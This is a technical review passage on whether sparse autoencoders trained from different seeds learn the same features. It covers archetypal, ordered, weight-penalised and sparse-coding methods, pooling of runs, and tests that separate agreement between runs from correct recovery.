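With a shared dictionary, researchers can also keep old labels when they add a new network. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only an encoder, a decoder and biases to connect the new network to the existing latents. When they added Gemma-3 this way, after leaving it out of the original training, it reached 98 per cent of the explained variance of its own separate SAE. A linear map from Gemma-3's activations to those of a model already in the dictionary reached only 69 per cent.

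The networks share latents only within one joint dictionary, though. If another team trains a joint dictionary on the same networks from a new seed, its latent 17 may represent something else. Ognev and colleagues report that explained variance differed by at most 0.003 across three seeds, but runs can reconstruct equally well with quite different latents.

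## Can training be changed so that runs agree?

Researchers would not need to match or translate dictionaries if separate runs found the same features. Some have tried to achieve this by restricting the decoder directions, the weights or the codes during training, and others by merging the results of many runs.

### Decoder directions made from data points

In a standard SAE, a decoder direction can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, allow only weighted averages of real activations. They group the activations into clusters with k-means, take the mean of each cluster (its centroid), and build direction j as

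dⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ cᵢ,

where the cᵢ are the centroids and the weights wⱼᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The averages of three points in a plane fill the triangle between them. With many points, they fill a region called the convex hull. Training adjusts the weights but not the centroids. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each direction, so that it can lie slightly outside the hull.

On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the mean cosine similarity between matched directions of two runs was 0.542 for a TopK SAE and 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The two methods explained nearly the same share of the variance, 89.5 and 89.3 per cent respectively. Convex NMF, an older method that also averages data points, reached a cosine similarity of 0.933 but explained only 55.5 per cent of the variance.

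### A shared starting point looks like agreement

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes this gain to the way training starts. In Fel and colleagues' implementation, direction j begins exactly at centroid j, and every run uses the same centroids. Two runs therefore start with identical decoders and differ only in their encoder weights and the order of the data.

Brzozowski and Chung measured the distance between two runs' dictionaries throughout training to see whether the runs move towards each other. They defined distance as 1 minus the cosine between each direction and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, averaged over the dictionary. On Pythia-160M, two standard TopK SAEs with random starts ended about 0.17 apart after 50 million tokens. Two archetypal SAEs with shared centroids but random weights began 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart. When the archetypal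 SAEs used their usual start instead, the distance was zero throughout.

They also trained a standard TopK SAE whose decoder started at the centroids but could then move freely. The table compares the distances between runs after one-to-one matching.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
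| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Standard, started at centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The runs agreed most with the shared start and no constraint, so the constraint can't have caused their agreement. On Pythia, the constraint also reduced explained variance by a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues also couldn't get competitive reconstructions on text with archetypal SAEs, so they left these SAEs out of their comparison.

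The vision test used images of only one class, rabbits, and its explained variance was far below what Fel and colleagues reported, so the constraint may do better on larger datasets. Brzozowski and Chung also did not search over settings.

Their other objection is that if all activations share a large mean, any directions built from them point roughly the same way, so the cosine between them is high. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), makes them exact opposites. For the Pythia centroids, subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine between pairs from 0.362 to 0.002. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their activations, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

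A shared initialization can still be useful as a convention. Teams that start from the same published centroids may get similar dictionaries, which would let them exchange labels. But their agreement would not be evidence that the data determine the features.

The same doubt applies to comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned that the Gemma Scope SAEs shared one seed, so some matches between SAEs from different layers could be left over from their common starting weights. Retraining one layer's SAE from a new seed and repeating the match would show how many of the matches come from the shared seed.

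### Putting the latents in order

Nested dropout orders the coordinates of a linear autoencoder. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) adapt it to sparse codes. Their ordered SAE is a TopK SAE that reconstructs each input from latent 1 alone, from latents 1 and 2, and so on. The loss is a weighted average of all these reconstruction errors, which favours putting the most important features first, as in the linear case. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use only a few cut-offs, so latents between two cut-offs can still swap positions.

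Wang and colleagues first used synthetic data with 100 known directions in 80 dimensions. Five directions were active in each sample, and some were much more common than others. For a standard SAE, matched directions had a mean cosine of 0.572 between runs but only 0.479 with the true directions, so the runs probably shared some errors. The ordered SAE scored 0.664 between runs and 0.814 against the true directions. If each run's errors are independent, two runs should have a cosine of about 0.814² = 0.66 with each other, which matches the measured value.

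The ordered SAE also reconstructed these data best, which surprised Wang and colleagues. In a second synthetic test, with 32 directions in 16 dimensions, its advantage in agreement disappeared. It matched the true directions about as well as TopK did but had a higher reconstruction error, and it was better only at putting the directions in order.

On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAE had a higher average cosine than Matryoshka SAEs only for the first one to two thousand of its 4,096 latents, and a lower one over the whole dictionary. The order of the latents was similar between seeds, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The ordered SAE also reconstructed slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses.

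In an experiment on Pythia-70M, two ordered SAEs trained from the same seed on different text collections had nearly the same order of latents and a mean cosine of 0.8, well above the figures for different seeds. Wang and colleagues think the late latents had hardly moved from their initial values because these latents take part in so few reconstructions. In support of this, the latents in a trained ordered SAE were in nearly the same order as at initialization.

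### Penalising the weights

Jedryszek and Crook add an L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights. In their language-model SAEs, every decoder direction has length 1, so the decoder part of the penalty is constant and only the encoder weights can shrink. If a latent contributes little to the reconstruction, shrinking its encoder weights to zero can then lower the loss.

They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three seeds and counted shared latents using Paulo and Belrose's rule. Among latents still alive after training, the shared fraction rose from less than 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

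The penalty also killed about 90 per cent of the latents. With k = 40, 1,699 survived, whereas all 16,384 survived without the penalty. The shared latents were therefore 2 per cent of 16,384, or about 330, without the penalty and 35 per cent of 1,699, or about 600, with it. So their number may have only doubled, and most of the rise in the percentage may have come from the smaller total. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

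They also tested steering, which adds a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it generates text. A language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's concept. The success rate was 6.3 per cent without the penalty and 13.0 per cent with it. However, only 185 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had usable explanations and were tested, compared with all 300 from the other SAE. If we count the untested latents as failures, the rate with the penalty falls to 8.0 per cent.

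### Solving for each code separately

An SAE's encoder computes the whole code in one pass. In 2024, O'Neill and colleagues found that such codes can be worse than codes optimised separately for each input, even with the same dictionary. A poor code also makes the dictionary worse, because training adjusts each decoder direction using the inputs on which its latent is active.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, therefore remove the encoder. For each input x and the current dictionary W, their method, ConSDL, searches for the nonnegative code a that minimises

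½||x − Wa − b||² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ,

where b is a constant vector. The penalty makes every activation too small. If x − b is twice a single direction of length 1 and λ is 0.5, the best activation is 1.5 instead of 2. ConSDL therefore keeps the chosen latents and fits their activations again without the penalty, which gives 2. It then holds the codes fixed and updates the dictionary, with an extra penalty when two latents with very similar directions are active on the same input.

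Choi and colleagues generated 16 synthetic datasets that differed in the number of true directions and in how unevenly those directions occurred. ConSDL recovered the directions and the codes almost perfectly in all 16, while standard SAEs did well only on the easier ones. Solving for the codes after training helped when the dictionary was good. For a ReLU SAE with 3,072 latents, it raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.833 to 0.975. But for a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents, whose directions were mostly wrong, the correlation stayed at 0.023. Better codes need to be part of training because solving for them afterwards doesn't correct wrong directions.

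On real activations from two vision and two language models, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, and the correlation between their activations was 0.78. Six other types of SAE averaged about 0.71 and 0.57. Relative to the best of the six on each measure, the gains were 1.9 per cent for directions and 13.3 per cent for activations, so the main improvement is that matched latents activate on more similar inputs.

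ConSDL's reconstructions were about as good as those of the other SAEs. Probes that read one or five latents gave mixed results. With one latent, ConSDL had the best score on the vision model CLIP, 0.52 compared with 0.49 for the runner-up. With five latents on DINOv2, it scored 0.50, below the best SAE's 0.54. Training takes more computation because every input requires an iterative search instead of one pass through an encoder. Choi and colleagues tested only fairly small models, so it is unclear whether the method is practical for large ones.

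Their ablation experiment also shows how a dictionary can score well for a bad reason. They left out parts of the method and counted the duplicates in each dictionary of 12,288 latents. A duplicate is a latent with almost the same direction as another latent.

| Version | Cosine between runs, CLIP | Duplicates, CLIP | Cosine between runs, Pythia-160M | Duplicates, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
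| Sparse coding alone | 0.84 | 9,270 | 0.29 | 2,144 |
| With refitted activations | 0.85 | 5,564 | 0.84 | 3,191 |
| Full method | 0.78 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

Runs of the full method agree less than runs of the version with thousands of duplicates. Duplicates raise the average because each one is counted separately. If nine of ten latents are duplicates of one shared direction and the tenth has a cosine of zero with its match, the mean cosine is 0.9, although the runs share only one of two distinct directions. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates before comparing runs, the score fell for the version with refitted activations but stayed high for the full method.

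### Pooling the features of many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues keep the training objective unchanged and combine finished runs. They go through the decoder directions of several SAEs in turn, adding each one to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every direction already there is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled direction recurs among the source runs and use the 16,384 most frequent as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, which they train briefly on about 2 million tokens.

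A modest number of source runs was enough to reduce the share of unstable latents considerably, with almost the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE. After the same brief training, a dictionary built from the least frequent directions did worse than a randomly initialized SAE.

Scores on other tests changed slightly in both directions. The average score of the latents' explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and the score of a probe that reads a single latent improved from 0.656 to 0.673. Scores got slightly worse on two tests of how selectively removing latents removes information, falling from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

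Pooling can't fill a whole dictionary with features that recur in every run. About half the latents in an ordinary run are stable, and they are roughly the same ones each time, so adding runs doesn't produce many more. The rest of the pooled dictionary is filled with features that recur less often. In one pooled dictionary, the lowest reappearance probability was about 0.3 before the brief training, which then pushed some latents lower.

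Training the source runs takes the most compute. Each used 1 billion tokens, so a pool of ten requires 10 billion and the full set of 96 requires 96 billion. The language model's activations can be reused, since every run sees the same data. A small pool takes less compute but gives rougher estimates. With four source runs, a feature that recurs only half the time still has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three other runs.

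For comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to errors in low-variance directions. This reduced the unstable share too, but explained variance fell substantially.

### The same wrong axes every time

PCA has no random start, so its runs agree perfectly. Suppose that two causes produce the data. One moves the activations along a = (1, 0) and the other along b = (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees away. Each input contains one cause, with strength 1 or −1, and all four cases are equally common. The covariance matrix has the rows (0.82, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.18), and its leading direction is

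p = (0.95, 0.32).

This is the direction halfway between the causes. Every run finds it, up to sign, and more data only make the estimate more precise. Its cosine with each cause is 0.95, so it would count as a match for either one at a threshold of 0.7. The second principal direction, (−0.32, 0.95), has an absolute cosine of 0.32 with each cause. A sparse dictionary that uses one latent per input could represent both causes exactly.

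An ordering constraint can produce the same mistake in an SAE. Suppose the only inputs are a and b, which are equally common, and only one latent can be active at a time. If latent 1 represents a and latent 2 represents b, the full reconstruction is perfect. Latent 1 alone loses b, which is half the inputs, so the average squared error is 0.5. If the two errors have equal weight, the ordered loss is 0.25.

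If latent 1 instead points along p and is active on every input, the error is 0.1 whether or not latent 2 is available, and the loss is 0.10. The mixed direction is therefore better than the correct dictionary under this loss. (It stops being better when the reconstruction from latent 1 alone has less than a fifth of the weight.)

This example contradicts a theorem in Wang and colleagues' paper, which states that the ordered loss recovers the true dictionary whenever that dictionary's spark is large enough for sparse codes to be unique. The proof relies on a lemma that any minimum of the ordered loss also minimises the full reconstruction error. The lemma fails here because the ordered loss has a minimum at an incorrect dictionary, and only the correct one brings the full error to zero. The good recovery on their synthetic data is still evidence that ordering can help, but it doesn't show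 that ordering always will.

### Tests that separate agreement from correctness

On synthetic data, we can compare each run with the true factors as well as with other runs. Choi and colleagues found that, across their synthetic datasets and methods, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true factors at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. Agreement is therefore a useful clue when the true factors are unknown. But a correlation across a particular set of methods doesn't rule out exceptions, and PCA on the data above would be one.

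Fel and colleagues tested SAEs on known factors using activations from pretrained vision models. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs on the models' activations for these images. For each object, they found the latent that best predicted whether it was present. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.814 for TopK and 0.945 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. With 20 objects, always answering "absent" would score 0.80, so the TopK result is weaker than it looks.

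A shared start can't produce a high score here by itself, because the test compares latents with objects instead of with another run. So the result is better evidence for archetypal SAEs than their agreement between seeds, although the centroids may explain part of it. The dictionary also had exactly as many latents as there were objects, and nobody would know the right number for a language model.

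Starting runs from independent initialisations tests whether the data make them agree. Everything that affects the initial decoder, including any centroids, has to differ between runs, and the distance between runs should start high and fall during training. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose changed the initial weights but kept the order of the data, whereas Fel and colleagues changed the order but kept the initial decoder. Neither choice would expose the error in the PCA example, because PCA returns p from any start.

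We can detect it with an intervention if we know which cause each input contains. In the correct sparse dictionary, removing the latent for a changes only the inputs that contain a. Removing the component along p takes away 90 per cent of the squared length of every input, including those without a, so p can't represent a alone.

Comparing the effects of interventions between runs is not enough. Li's test checks whether removing matched latents has the same effect on a model's output, which detects latents that point the same way but respond to different inputs. But two runs of PCA would pass it, because removing p has the same effect in both. For a language model, the corresponding check would use pairs of texts that differ in one property and test whether removing the latent changes the model's response to that property but not to related ones.
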